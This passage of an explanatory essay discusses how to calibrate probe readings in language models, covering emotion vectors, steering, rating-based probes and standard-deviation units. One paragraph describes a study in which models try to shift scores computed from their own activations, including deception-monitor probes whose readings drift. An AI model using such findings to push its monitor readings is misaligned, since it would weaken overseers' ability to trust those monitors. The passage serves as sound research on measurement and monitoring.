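Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

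With μₑ for the mean activation over the stories about emotion e, and μ for the mean over all the emotions, the vector for e is

vₑ = μₑ − μ

This is a difference of means that uses stories about the other emotions in place of texts without the concept. The vector for "afraid" therefore points from the average emotional story toward the fearful ones, and a text without fear won't necessarily score zero.

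The scores sometimes responded to features of the text that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They kept enough of these directions to cover half of the variance, and subtracted from each emotion vector its part along each of them:

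vₑ − Σ (vₑ·uₖ) uₖ

Here each uₖ is one of the removed directions, scaled to length 1. After this step, changes in activation along these directions don't affect v·h. Removing them is somewhat like a precaution against matrix effects, but it covers only the kinds of variation found in neutral text. The cleaned vectors gave less noisy scores from token to token, but the main findings held without the cleaning too.

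### Prompts that differ in one number

In large collections of documents, the vectors responded most strongly to passages about the right emotion. But a probe can pass such a test by picking up vocabulary. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built similar vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from more than two million generated stories. Word frequencies alone separated the two sides of each pair in the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. A probe could therefore do very well on new stories by detecting only the words typical of each side.

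Changing a number inside a fixed sentence rules this out. Sofroniew and colleagues used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from safe to dangerous doses. They read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the "afraid" vector activates increasingly strongly as the dose becomes life-threatening, while the "calm" vector activates less.

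The study has six such templates, each with curves for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm", according to *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026), which repeats the experiment on another model. In another template, the number is how many hours the user has gone without food, and "afraid" rises there too. The scores are cosine similarities, v·h divided by the lengths of v and h, so the growth of the residual stream from layer to layer doesn't inflate them. They stay between about −0.08 and 0.08, so the whole response to a dangerous dose covers a small part of the possible range from −1 to 1.

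In a second Tylenol prompt, the user claims to feel great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared versions with doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, which differ by a single digit. In early layers, they found no clear systematic difference at that digit. In later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, and the difference peaked just before the reply. A response curve could be flat in an early layer but rise in a later one, so a calibration would have to specify both the layer and the token.

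The user in this prompt isn't afraid, so the score may not measure the user's fear. In a separate test on eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores just before the reply predicted scores during the reply better (r = 0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The Tylenol curve therefore probably tracks how much alarm the coming reply will express. This doesn't establish whether a given number of milligrams corresponds to a known amount of alarm.

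### The same test in open models

Hong rebuilt all 171 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights. Six templates with four emotions each gave 24 curves, and 19 of them went in the expected direction. Twenty had a rank correlation stronger than 0.7 in either direction, so the score rose or fell fairly consistently as the number grew. At least one of those 20 must therefore have gone the wrong way. A laboratory could still calibrate with such a curve, as it does with the falling curve of a competitive assay, but the wrong direction casts doubt on whether the probe measures the emotion it is named after.

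The sizes of the scores can't be compared between the two models. Hong gives a range of −1.5 to 2.0 for Llama and calls the values cosines, but no cosine can exceed 1, so they must be on some other scale.

Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 on three open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. They reused the prompt in which the user feels great, added two other medicines, and included a control in which the number is harmless.

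| Prompt | Amounts | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 1,000 to 9,000 mg | 9 |
| Cough syrup | 100 to 900 ml | 9 |
| Ibuprofen | 100 to 19,200 mg | 14 |
| Steps walked | 1,000 to 9,000 | 9 |

The control keeps almost all the wording of the Tylenol prompt, but the user has walked {X} steps and wants to do more. It works like a cross-reactivity test, because the readings of a probe that responds to large numbers in general would rise here too. In all three models, readings for the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues plotted rose with the dose of each medicine and hardly changed with the number of steps.

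However, they chose those vectors for showing this pattern. For each of the 1,036 vectors, they averaged the rise across the three medicines, subtracted the change for steps, and plotted the two highest-scoring vectors per model. With so many candidates, some would show the pattern to some degree by chance. They also plotted a random direction for comparison, which stayed flat, but it was only one direction and they hadn't selected it from many candidates. A stricter test would choose the vectors using Tylenol and steps, then check whether they also rise with ibuprofen. The original study is less exposed to this problem because "afraid" and "calm" are the obvious emotions to pick beforehand.

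In the same paper, Scherbakov and colleagues used ordinary text as another graded series. They took 4,000 Amazon reviews with one, two, four or five stars and defined a sentiment direction as the mean activation of the five-star reviews minus that of the one-star reviews. Along this direction, the four groups fell in the order of their ratings at every layer, even though the two-star and four-star reviews were not used to define it. Here people assigned the grades, and the wording of the texts varied freely. But the result is for groups of 1,000 reviews and does not show how accurately one could infer a single review's rating from its score.

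### Stated preferences and steering

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared their probes with how much the model prefers each activity, a quantity that appears nowhere in the prompt. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They then used the choices to compute Elo scores, which are used in chess to rate players from wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

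They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and read the emotion probes on the words that named it. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These correlations are strong for probes not trained on preferences, but they would make a poor calibration, because a correlation of 0.71 leaves half of the variance unexplained. A straight-line estimate of an activity's Elo score from its "blissful" score would typically be off by about 70 percent of the spread of the Elo scores.

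The score could also correlate with preference without affecting it. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding an emotion vector to the activations on the words of half the activities, at a strength of 0.5 times the typical length of an activation. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain raises an even chance of winning to 77 percent. Among the 35 emotions they tried, those whose scores correlated more strongly with preference also shifted it more when added (r = 0.85).

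This supports the case for calibration, because a direction that changes the model's choices is a better candidate for measurement than one that only reflects them. But a single strength gives only one point on a response curve, and the curve's shape depends on which effect one measures. Scherbakov and colleagues tried several strengths on 20 concept pairs in Qwen3-8B and counted how often the replies used words typical of the concept. The share rose almost linearly, from 1.87 percent without steering to 2.26, 2.83 and 3.99 percent at strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. At the same three strengths, a grade for how well the replies expressed the concept while staying relevant and fluent rose from 1.19 to 1.33 and then only to 1.35.

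The effect of steering on preferences did not replicate in Llama. Hong found that the effect had the opposite sign for 32 of 35 emotions, and that Elo scores changed very little. Adding "content", for instance, lowered them by 4.6 points on average. Hong attributes this to positive emotions lowering Llama's scores for harmful and unpleasant activities so sharply that the average over all steered activities fell.

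### Ratings as reference values

A dose of Tylenol is a known number, but it is not a rating of fear. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, assigned values to the concept itself by having a model rate short stories. After each sentence of a story, they asked Llama 3.1 8B how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. Instead of taking the single most likely answer, they weighted each number by the probability the model gave it:

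y = (1/10) · Σ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 10

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60 percent and 8 a probability of 40 percent, the average is 7.4 and the assigned value is 0.74.

In separate runs, the model processed only the story, with no question about any emotion, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. They fitted a linear probe on 2,500 stories to predict the ratings from these activations, then tested it on 500 others. The probe's root-mean-square error was 0.09 for both the emotions and a set of genres, or just under one point on the ten-point scale. It was 0.11 for a set of unrelated concepts.

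Bigelow and colleagues plotted the probe's predictions against the ratings and found a systematic bias, most of which they corrected with isotonic regression. A linear probe can easily produce such a bias because its output is unbounded while the ratings stop at 0 and 1, and because a penalty on large weights pulls predictions toward the average.

The method keeps its curve from falling by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. Suppose four equally large groups of sentences have predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and mean ratings of 0.05, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.90. The second and third ratings are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.325. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 then become 0.05 and 0.90, while 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.325. The correction removes the bias, but it also removes the differences between scores on the flat part of the curve. The method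 also needs a lot of data, probably more than Mishra and colleagues had, but 2,500 stories with a rating after every sentence supply many points.

The labels here are graded rather than yes or no, so the fitted curve gives a rating instead of a probability. Bigelow and colleagues also used one set of stories for fitting and another for testing, just as a laboratory checks its calibration curve with separate controls. Of the studies that read a concept from text, theirs comes closest to a calibrated probe.

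But the ratings that the paper calls "ground truth" come from the same model that the probe reads. The calibrated probe predicts what Llama would answer if asked how sad the story is, so if Llama overrates the sadness of every story, the probe will too. The reference preparation for anti-Müllerian hormone, which took its value from existing immunoassays, has a similar weakness.

The rating scale also mixes amounts with probabilities. For the unrelated concepts, the prompt defines 0 as "very unlikely" and 10 as "very likely", so a high rating means the concept probably applies, even if the story contains little of it. For genres, 0 means the genre does not fit and 5 means "neutral", so it is unclear how much of the genre a 5 represents. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the ratings as the model's beliefs about the story.

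### Probes trained on numbers

Some probes have had units from the start because researchers trained them on values from outside the model. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did this with dates and the coordinates of places to show that language models represent space and time. The reference values are reliable because facts such as Oslo's latitude are well established. But a probe output of 60 degrees for Oslo and 42 for Rome indicates the model's representation of each city's location, not that the text about Oslo contains more of some concept.

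The size of a number is a cleaner case for graded inputs, since the number 300 has a known size by definition. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five carrier sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged the activations for each number. The paper then asks what determines the distance between the activations for two numbers m and n. It compares two formulas:

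- linear: distance = a + b·|m − n|
- logarithmic: distance = a + b·|log m − log n|

The logarithmic formula fit the distances better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the main analysis, in both main models, and the same was true for durations and lengths. For numbers in Llama, it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance at the best layers, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the linear formula. Under the logarithmic formula, 10 and 100 are as far apart as 100 and 1,000. Similarly, in human perception, the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing, a property known as Weber's law.

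If a probe's score s rose with the logarithm of the amount x, as s = a + b·ln x, an error of δ in the score would multiply the estimated amount by e^(δ/b). With δ at one fifth of b, the estimate would be 22 percent too high at every amount, so 10 would be estimated as 12.2 and 500 as 611. An immunoassay's relative error varies more because its curve flattens at both ends. Calibrators for a logarithmic probe should be spaced by ratio, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, because evenly spaced amounts would crowd together at the top of the logarithmic scale.

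The result doesn't establish that any probe score has this shape, because distances between activations depend on all of their entries and a probe measures only one direction. Cacioli cites an earlier study in which linear probes recovered numbers best on a linear scale, and considers the two findings compatible, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. Cacioli also notes that other smooth compressions would fit the distances about as well.

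The activations also reflect how a number is written. The number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 55 to 63 percent for the logarithm of the size. This matters for the ibuprofen series, where the doses go from three digits to five, while the control on steps always has four. Cacioli found that equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit. A curve made with milligrams might therefore not work for a prompt that gives the dose in grams.

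A clear pattern in the activations also doesn't mean the model uses it. At an early layer of Llama, pushing the activations along the direction of number size changed the model's comparisons four times as much as pushing them along random directions. At a late layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

The study's most useful warning for calibration is that a perfect fit to the reference inputs can be no evidence that a probe measures anything. Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of each number from its activation, and it fitted perfectly at every layer because it had 4,096 weights and only 26 values to match. The same thing can happen with the calm texts from the anger example, whose activations are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Setting w = (1, 2, 4) gives them scores of 5 and 9, while w = (1, 4, 2) gives them 9 and 5. When there are more weights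 than texts, there is almost always some w that produces any given set of scores, including the right values in shuffled order. Cacioli therefore could not use the perfect fit to pick a layer.

The emotion vectors avoid this problem. Their thousands of weights come from the stories and were not adjusted to the Tylenol prompts, so those prompts are an independent test of the "afraid" vector, whose reading rises with the dose. A calibration curve would add only a few parameters, such as the four in the formula used for immunoassays, and a dozen or so reference inputs could be enough to fit them. It is safer to fit the probe on one set of texts and the curve on another.

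### An inverted curve, tested on new questions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, did a full calibration of this kind, including the inverse, but in the opposite direction: they wanted to make a model express a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, to a requested degree. They trained a small network that shifts the model's activations toward a described trait, with one setting that controls how far. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the trait in each response from 0 to 100.

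For each of seven traits, they measured the mean rating at several settings on ten questions, fitted an isotonic curve, and inverted it to find the setting that should produce a requested rating. They then tested these settings on ten new questions. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, requested ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced mean ratings of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Over all seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points in the three models.

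Those averages cover only requests within the range of the fitted curve. Of the 28 requests for each model, 22 were within range for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Jin and colleagues marked the others as unreachable before the test, much as a laboratory declines to report a concentration outside its quantifiable range. Each result is a mean over 100 responses, so a single response could be much further from the target.

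The curves differed between traits and changed when the network changed. After further training, the setting needed for a sycophancy rating of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues measured new curves before using the updated network, just as laboratories run calibrators on every plate because the curve can change between plates.

This shows that a curve can be fitted to graded inputs in a language model and then inverted with a known error. But the known quantity here is the strength of the intervention, and the measured quantity is a rating of the model's output. A calibrated probe would have to use the activation of an unfamiliar text to estimate how much of the concept the text contains.

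None of these studies does that with amounts fixed independently of the model. For the Tylenol series, it would mean fitting a curve to the scores for some of the doses, using it to convert the scores for the remaining doses back into milligrams, and reporting the error. A harder test would use new wordings, since the curve may change from one context to another. It would also help to know whether the six templates give consistent results. If 6,000 milligrams of Tylenol and 40 hours without food gave the same "afraid" score, a third prompt with that score could be reported as equivalent to either, and only further tests could show whether the two represent the same amount of fear.

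## The case for a unit without a concentration

The Tylenol and fasting prompts can give the "afraid" score a scale in milligrams or hours, but neither unit converts to an amount of fear. In a more modest approach, researchers skip that conversion and state each reading relative to how much readings ordinarily vary over a described set of inputs. They also report how much the reading changes when they repeat the measurement with fresh inputs. IQ scores work this way. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of a reference population, and retesting shows how much a person's score fluctuates, but 130 doesn't mean 30 percent more intelligence than 100.

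Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, develops this approach in detail. The paper reads single neurons and not linear probes, in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model that writes code. A neuron here is one of the 147,456 hidden units in the model's MLPs, and its output at each token is a single number. Wilam argues that a reading counts as a measurement only if the researcher states four things:

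- the population of inputs
- the unit
- evidence that the numbers come from the model's response and not just from the prompts or the arithmetic
- for comparisons between stages of training, the smallest change the method can detect

None of the four is an amount of a concept.

### Three sets of prompts

The concepts are Python constructs, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`. A prompt with a loop also has variable names, nesting and other surrounding code, and a neuron's output varies with all of it. Results from a few handwritten prompts may hold only for those prompts. Passages of real code are more varied, but it is hard to say what population they represent.

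Wilam generates the prompts from a written list of everything that can surround a construct, with the rate of each feature in 253,398 public Python files. The generator draws the surroundings at those rates and logs every draw. It produces three sets:

- Set A has the construct in its role, such as a working `for` loop.
- Set B has the same token outside that role, such as the word "for" in a comment, a string or a name.
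- Set C is ordinary code, drawn without regard to any construct.

Each construct has 720 prompts in set A and 720 in set B. Subtracting the response to B from the response to A should remove the response to the word and leave the response to the loop. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs and kept 169 for the main results, excluding the other 19 because the model's tokenizer too often merged or split the text at the point where Wilam reads the neurons.

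### Each neuron's ordinary spread

Set C supplies the unit. Wilam calculates the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of each neuron's output over ordinary code, and converts an output x to

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

A neuron's entry for a construct is its average z over set A minus its average z over set B. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on ordinary code. If it averages 2.2 on `for` loops and 1.4 on the word "for" elsewhere, its average z is 3 on the loops and 1 on the word, so its entry is 2. For a neuron with a standard deviation of 20, the same raw difference of 0.8 would give an entry of 0.04. Together, the 147,456 entries form the construct's calibrated concept profile.

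A neuron's ordinary behaviour also depends on the token's position in the code. Wilam therefore calculates a separate μ₀ and σ₀ for each of 20 kinds of position, defined by token type and by which fifth of the prompt the token falls in.

### The noise unit

To find out how much a profile depends on the particular prompts, Wilam draws all of them twice. The two draws, called twins, use the same eight basic shapes of each construct with new names and new surroundings. The distance between their profiles is

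d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. This distance is the noise unit, or twin unit, and Wilam states other differences between profiles as multiples of it. The median cosine between twins was 0.986, which makes d about 0.17.

The noise unit understates the full uncertainty because the twins share their basic shapes. ICH's rule about diluting controls separately from calibrators guards against the same kind of shared error. Wilam noticed the problem when correcting agreement scores for noise pushed about 150 of the 188 constructs above 1, the highest possible score. The paper therefore computes its error intervals by resampling the shapes and keeps the noise unit for expressing distances.

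Agreement between twins is also weak evidence that a model has learned anything. The twins' profiles still had cosines of 0.71 and 0.72 in two untrained copies of the network with random weights, so much of the repeatability comes from the prompts and the architecture.

### Nine checks before any reading

Wilam allows a set of prompts to be used on a model only after nine checks. These are the results on the fully pretrained model:

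| Check | Constructs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between twins | 188 | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts needed | 31 | 56 of the 720 give a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile (median) |
| Prompt length | 31 | Affects 2.4% of neurons for the median construct, but 55% for `with` |
| Mix of surroundings | 188 | Re-weighting moves the profile by a median of 2.34 twin units |
| Width of error intervals | 188 | Right at the median, too narrow for 33 constructs |
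| Matching of nearby code in A and B | 8 | Outside the planned limit |
| Scrambled labels | 31 | Passed |
| Split halves | 31 | Passed |
| Minimum value set for σ₀ | 188 | Moves the profile by at most 0.035 twin units |

Only the two null tests, scrambled labels and split halves, can stop the measurement. In the first, Wilam shuffles the labels A and B among the prompts, so that any remaining profile is due to chance. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of these chance profiles, and at least 7.2 times as large for every construct. In the second, Wilam splits one set in half and subtracts one half from the other. The real profile was typically 12.8 times as large as the 95th percentile of these differences.

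These tests are more like an immunoassay's blanks than its control samples, because no prompt in Wilam's sets contains a known amount of anything to recover. They can show that a profile is not due to chance alone, but not that its size is correct.

The other seven checks have no pass mark. Each limits what one may conclude, and the limit from the mix of surroundings is the most serious for anyone who wants a portable unit. Wilam logged every draw, so the prompts can be re-weighted to different proportions of, say, nested and unnested code without rerunning the model. The re-weighted profiles still resembled the originals (median cosine 0.91), but only 4 of the 188 stayed within one twin unit. As with a matrix effect in an immunoassay, the surroundings change the reading although the construct is the same. Wilam therefore compares profiles only over the same mix of prompts.

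The matching of nearby code failed more clearly. For eight constructs that contain other statements, such as `for`, `if` and `with`, the neighbouring code was supposed to match between sets A and B. The share of prompts with some neighbouring construct differed between the sets by 19 to 68 percentage points, above the planned limit of 15. Correcting the mismatch moved the profile of `for` by 2.95 twin units and that of `with` by 5.50, so those profiles partly reflect the neighbouring code.

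### A probe's accuracy and its margin

For 164 constructs, Wilam also trained linear probes on the residual stream to tell set A from set B. Their median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained model, against 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training, and 0.999 after both 84 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Most constructs were at 0.99 or above, so accuracy could no longer rank them or show whether the model was still changing.

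Accuracy counts the prompts on the correct side of the probe's boundary, so it can't rise once every prompt is on that side. The margin, a prompt's distance from the boundary, has no upper limit. Its median was 3.2 in the untrained model, then 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three trained stages. Between the last two stages, the margin fell for 149 of the 164 constructs, far more than chance would produce.

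A changing margin is still hard to interpret because the probe's units are arbitrary. Wilam reports that the margin began to fall at the same point as the raw size of the neurons' response. This could mean that the constructs became less distinct, or only that the activations shrank along the probe's direction. Dividing each margin by the spread of the probe's scores on ordinary code would help distinguish the two explanations.

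Performance scores can have reference points too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's R², the share of variance it explains, between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the R² that some simple part of the input already allows, and the ceiling is the best R² that the whole input allows:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the combined precision of those studies. On a new type of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data held less information, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. U, the share of the available information that a probe recovers, was about the same, at 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the drop in R² was not evidence of a worse internal representation. U describes a whole dataset and doesn't give a value for a single text.

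### When the unit shrinks

A unit based on ordinary spread has a weakness that Wilam found by following it through training. The profile's overall size, in units of σ₀, rose for 144 of 169 constructs. In the neurons' raw outputs, the size fell for 148 of them. The figures for the `for` loop are:

| Tokens of training | Raw size | Size in units of σ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 184.5 | 239.6 |
| 84 billion | 143.0 | 270.9 |
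| 2 trillion | 96.0 | 251.5 |

This happened because σ₀ shrank. Suppose a neuron's response to a loop falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while its ordinary standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.8. Its standardised entry then rises from 2.0 to 2.5, although the response is a third weaker. Someone who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that the model now responded more strongly to loops.

Wilam's rule is to use the standardised profile to decide which neurons respond most and the raw one to decide how large the response is. This is sensible within one network, but it defeats part of the unit's purpose, because raw outputs aren't comparable across neurons and standardised ones can mislead when compared across checkpoints. Comparing two different models would presumably pose the same problem, though Wilam has tested only one.

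The definition of "ordinary" also matters. When Wilam used fewer than 20 kinds of position, the 5 percent of neurons with the largest entries changed, and the new sets typically shared 73 to 87 percent of their members with the original ones. Depending on the version, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between twins for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs.

### Standard deviations for a probe score

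For a linear probe, the same idea takes only one line of arithmetic. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses

z = u·(h − h̄) / s

where h is the activation, u is a direction of length 1, h̄ is the mean activation over a set of reference prompts, and s is the standard deviation of the reference prompts' scores along u. A reading of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference mean. The study compares activations under two instructions and keeps u, h̄ and s the same for both. Standardising separately under each instruction would have set both means to zero and erased any average difference between them.

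This unit removes the effect of the arbitrary choices in the anger example. The four training texts scored 4, 2, −3 and −3, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.56, so the new text's score of 1 becomes 0.28 standard deviations. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 10 and the standard deviation to 35.6, while dropping the constant b moves the mean to 7 and the score to 8. The result is 0.28 in both cases. Changing coordinates also makes no difference, as long as w changes to match. But the unit depends on the choice of reference texts. If they had the same mean but half the standard deviation, the new text would be at 0.56.

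Spread can also go into the probe's direction. Martorell and Bianchi divide each entry of the difference of means by the variance of that entry:

wᵢ = (μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻) / σᵢ²

They then scale w to length 1. The formula divides by the variance rather than the standard deviation because this is equivalent to standardising the activations first. Dividing each entry hᵢ by its standard deviation σᵢ changes the difference of means to (μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻)/σᵢ, and applying these weights to hᵢ/σᵢ brings in the second σᵢ. Some models have an entry with enormous values that would dominate the score without this division. Martorell and Bianchi found that without it, the separation between high and low examples of a state collapsed or even changed sign over whole ranges of layers, so the choice of scale can decide whether a probe works.

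### Percentiles and pairs of reference points

Percentiles are an alternative to the standard deviation. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested whether models can raise or lower a score computed from their own activations when they see the score after every turn. They used 42 different scores, including probes for sentiment and truthfulness, and put them all on one scale:

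points = 50 + 100 · (score − median) / (P99 − P1)

P1 and P99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles over 256 reference sentences, and 100 points separate them. This common scale made it possible to average effects across scores that otherwise couldn't be compared. Models that chose their own sentences moved the scores by up to 24 points. Other tests had them repeat a fixed sentence, so they couldn't succeed through their choice of words. There, the largest difference between trying to raise a score and trying to lower it was 1.8 points. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21.5 points, so the 1.8-point difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

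With 256 sentences, only two or three lie beyond each percentile, so a few odd sentences can stretch or shrink the scale. A standard deviation would usually be steadier because it uses every sentence.

The same study shows why a difference in points means little unless the scores being compared were taken under the same conditions. It included safety monitors, which are probes for concepts such as deception, each with its own score from 0 to 100. Their scores for one fixed sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even when the feedback was random. Baldelli and colleagues could still measure effects of about one point by comparing sessions at the same turn, because the drift was the same under both instructions and cancelled out.

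Another option is to fix the scale at two points, as Celsius did with freezing and boiling water. Anthropic came close to this in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports emotion probe scores on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. Scores on simple factual questions served as zero, and prompts from mildly distressed users provided a comparison. Rewording some of the questions in positive terms lowered the "sadness" score from 0.014 to 0.007. That drop is about a sixth of the 0.043 gap the card reports between questions about the model's circumstances and prompts from distressed users. A ratio like this doesn't depend on the scale of the probe.

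This comparison depends on distressed users producing a similar response in every model. In Mythos Preview, users' distress produced clearly more "sadness" than questions about the model's own circumstances, while in most earlier models the two produced similar levels. Anthropic recognised that the new model might be responding more strongly to users, which would move the reference point and leave its response to its own circumstances unchanged. It therefore added a third set of prompts, made up of demanding tasks. In Mythos Preview, these produced about as much "joy" as the questions about its circumstances, whereas in other models they produced notably more. Anthropic concluded that the response to the model's own circumstances had become less negative. But this assumes that demanding tasks are a stable reference, and a sceptic could ask for a fourth set of prompts to check the third. Water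 freezes at the same temperature whichever thermometer one uses, but no prompt is guaranteed to produce the same response in every model.

### What such a unit can compare

Wilam's companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), uses the noise unit to test whether the same neurons keep responding to a construct as training continues, which requires no amounts. For each construct, it takes the 5 percent of neurons with the largest entries. Twins at the same checkpoint share 84 percent of this set, so a turnover of 16 percent is noise. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, the turnover beyond noise was 40 percentage points early in the main stretch of training. At the end it was still 30 points, which is about twice the noise.

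Wilam predicted that the sets would settle, but none of the 169 did. A method too noisy to detect settling would have produced the same result, so Wilam inserted artificial settling into the data. The analysis detected over 99 percent of the abrupt cases but missed gradual settling late in training. Probe accuracy stayed near 0.999 throughout and would not have revealed the turnover in the sets.

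The neurons in these sets also affect what the model does. For 16 constructs whose grammar constrains nearby tokens, Wilam switched off the set that was current at the end of training. This raised the model's prediction error more than switching off random neurons did, by a median of 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of that error). Switching off the set from 84 billion tokens into training had an effect Wilam could not distinguish from that of a random set. A list of neurons therefore goes out of date as the model trains, so researchers have to run the reference prompts again on each new version.

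A probe with a standard-deviation unit could support similar comparisons. Its user could check whether two versions of a prompt differ by more than the noise, or whether a text is unusual for its kind. For example, an anger probe might give an email a score of 6. If ordinary office mail has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the email is two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98 percent of such mail if the scores follow a bell curve. In a complaints department where the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 4, the same email is only half a standard deviation above the mean. Both readings are correct and can help someone decide which emails to read first.

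Neither reading measures how much anger the email contains. After calibration, zero is the average of the reference emails, not the absence of anger, and equal steps may still not be equal amounts of anger, as with the raw score. An email two standard deviations above the mean on both an anger probe and a fear probe is equally unusual in both respects, but it doesn't necessarily contain as much fear as anger. More reference emails would make the mean and standard deviation more precise but wouldn't change any of this.

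Wilam's experiments don't test whether the profile follows an amount, because each prompt either has the construct in its role (set A) or does not (set B). They include no graded series like the one for Tylenol doses. Sorting prompts into the two sets is also unusually easy for Python, because a parser can decide with certainty whether "for" starts a loop. For anger, people or another model would have to decide which texts belong in set A, so the unit would depend on their judgement even before anyone tried to measure an amount.

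## The case that a probe has no fixed quantity to measure

Sceptics doubt that "the amount of anger" is a single quantity, and if it isn't, a reference input has no true value. They doubt it because anger can't be measured out like a chemical. A chemist who dissolves a milligram of pure cortisol in a litre of serum knows the concentration without using an immunoassay, and can therefore check whether the assay is right. To estimate how much anger a text contains, or how strongly a model represents it, researchers have to train a probe, collect labels or observe the model's behaviour. If these methods give different answers, there is no weighed sample to settle which is right.

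A unit based on standard deviations doesn't remove this doubt, because two well-made anger probes could still respond to different properties of a text.

### Two accurate probes that disagree

The probe in the anger example had weights (2, 1, 1) and b = −7. A probe with weights (1, 2, 1) and b = −6.5 also scores both angry texts above zero and both calm texts below it, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. The table adds two unlabelled texts, an icy complaint and a good-natured rant.

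| Text | Activation | w = (2, 1, 1), b = −7 | w = (1, 2, 1), b = −6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry 1 | (4, 1, 2) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Angry 2 | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Icy complaint | (3, 1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Good-natured rant | (1, 3, 0) | −2 | 0.5 |
| Calm 1 | (1, 2, 0) | −3 | −1.5 |
| Calm 2 | (1, 0, 2) | −3 | −3.5 |

The original probe ranks the complaint as angrier, and the new one ranks the rant as angrier. Changing the unit can't reconcile the two rankings, because it never changes the order of the scores. Someone could label the two extra texts, but they would be deciding whether coldness or loudness counts more.

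Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, describes one way in which such disagreements arise. Let T be 1 if a text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let N do the same for a nuisance, a different attribute that often accompanies the concept. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α is 0.6, s₂ is 1 or 1.6 for texts with the concept and 0 or 0.6 for texts without it. Both scores separate the texts perfectly, but only s₂ changes when the nuisance changes and the concept stays the same.

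Klein trained probes to detect opinions of service in restaurant reviews where the opinions of food and service matched 90 percent of the time. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best. Klein then tested these nine on pairs of reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. The rewriting moved their service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between the scores for good and bad service. For 65 equally accurate probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses, changing the gender in a biography moved the score by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the two occupations, depending on the probe.

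Training on data without the correlation largely removed the average shift for the biographies, but up to 28 percent of it remained for the restaurant reviews. The problem is therefore partly fixable, and Klein explicitly declines to call probes invalid. But the fix works only for a nuisance the researcher has thought of and labelled.

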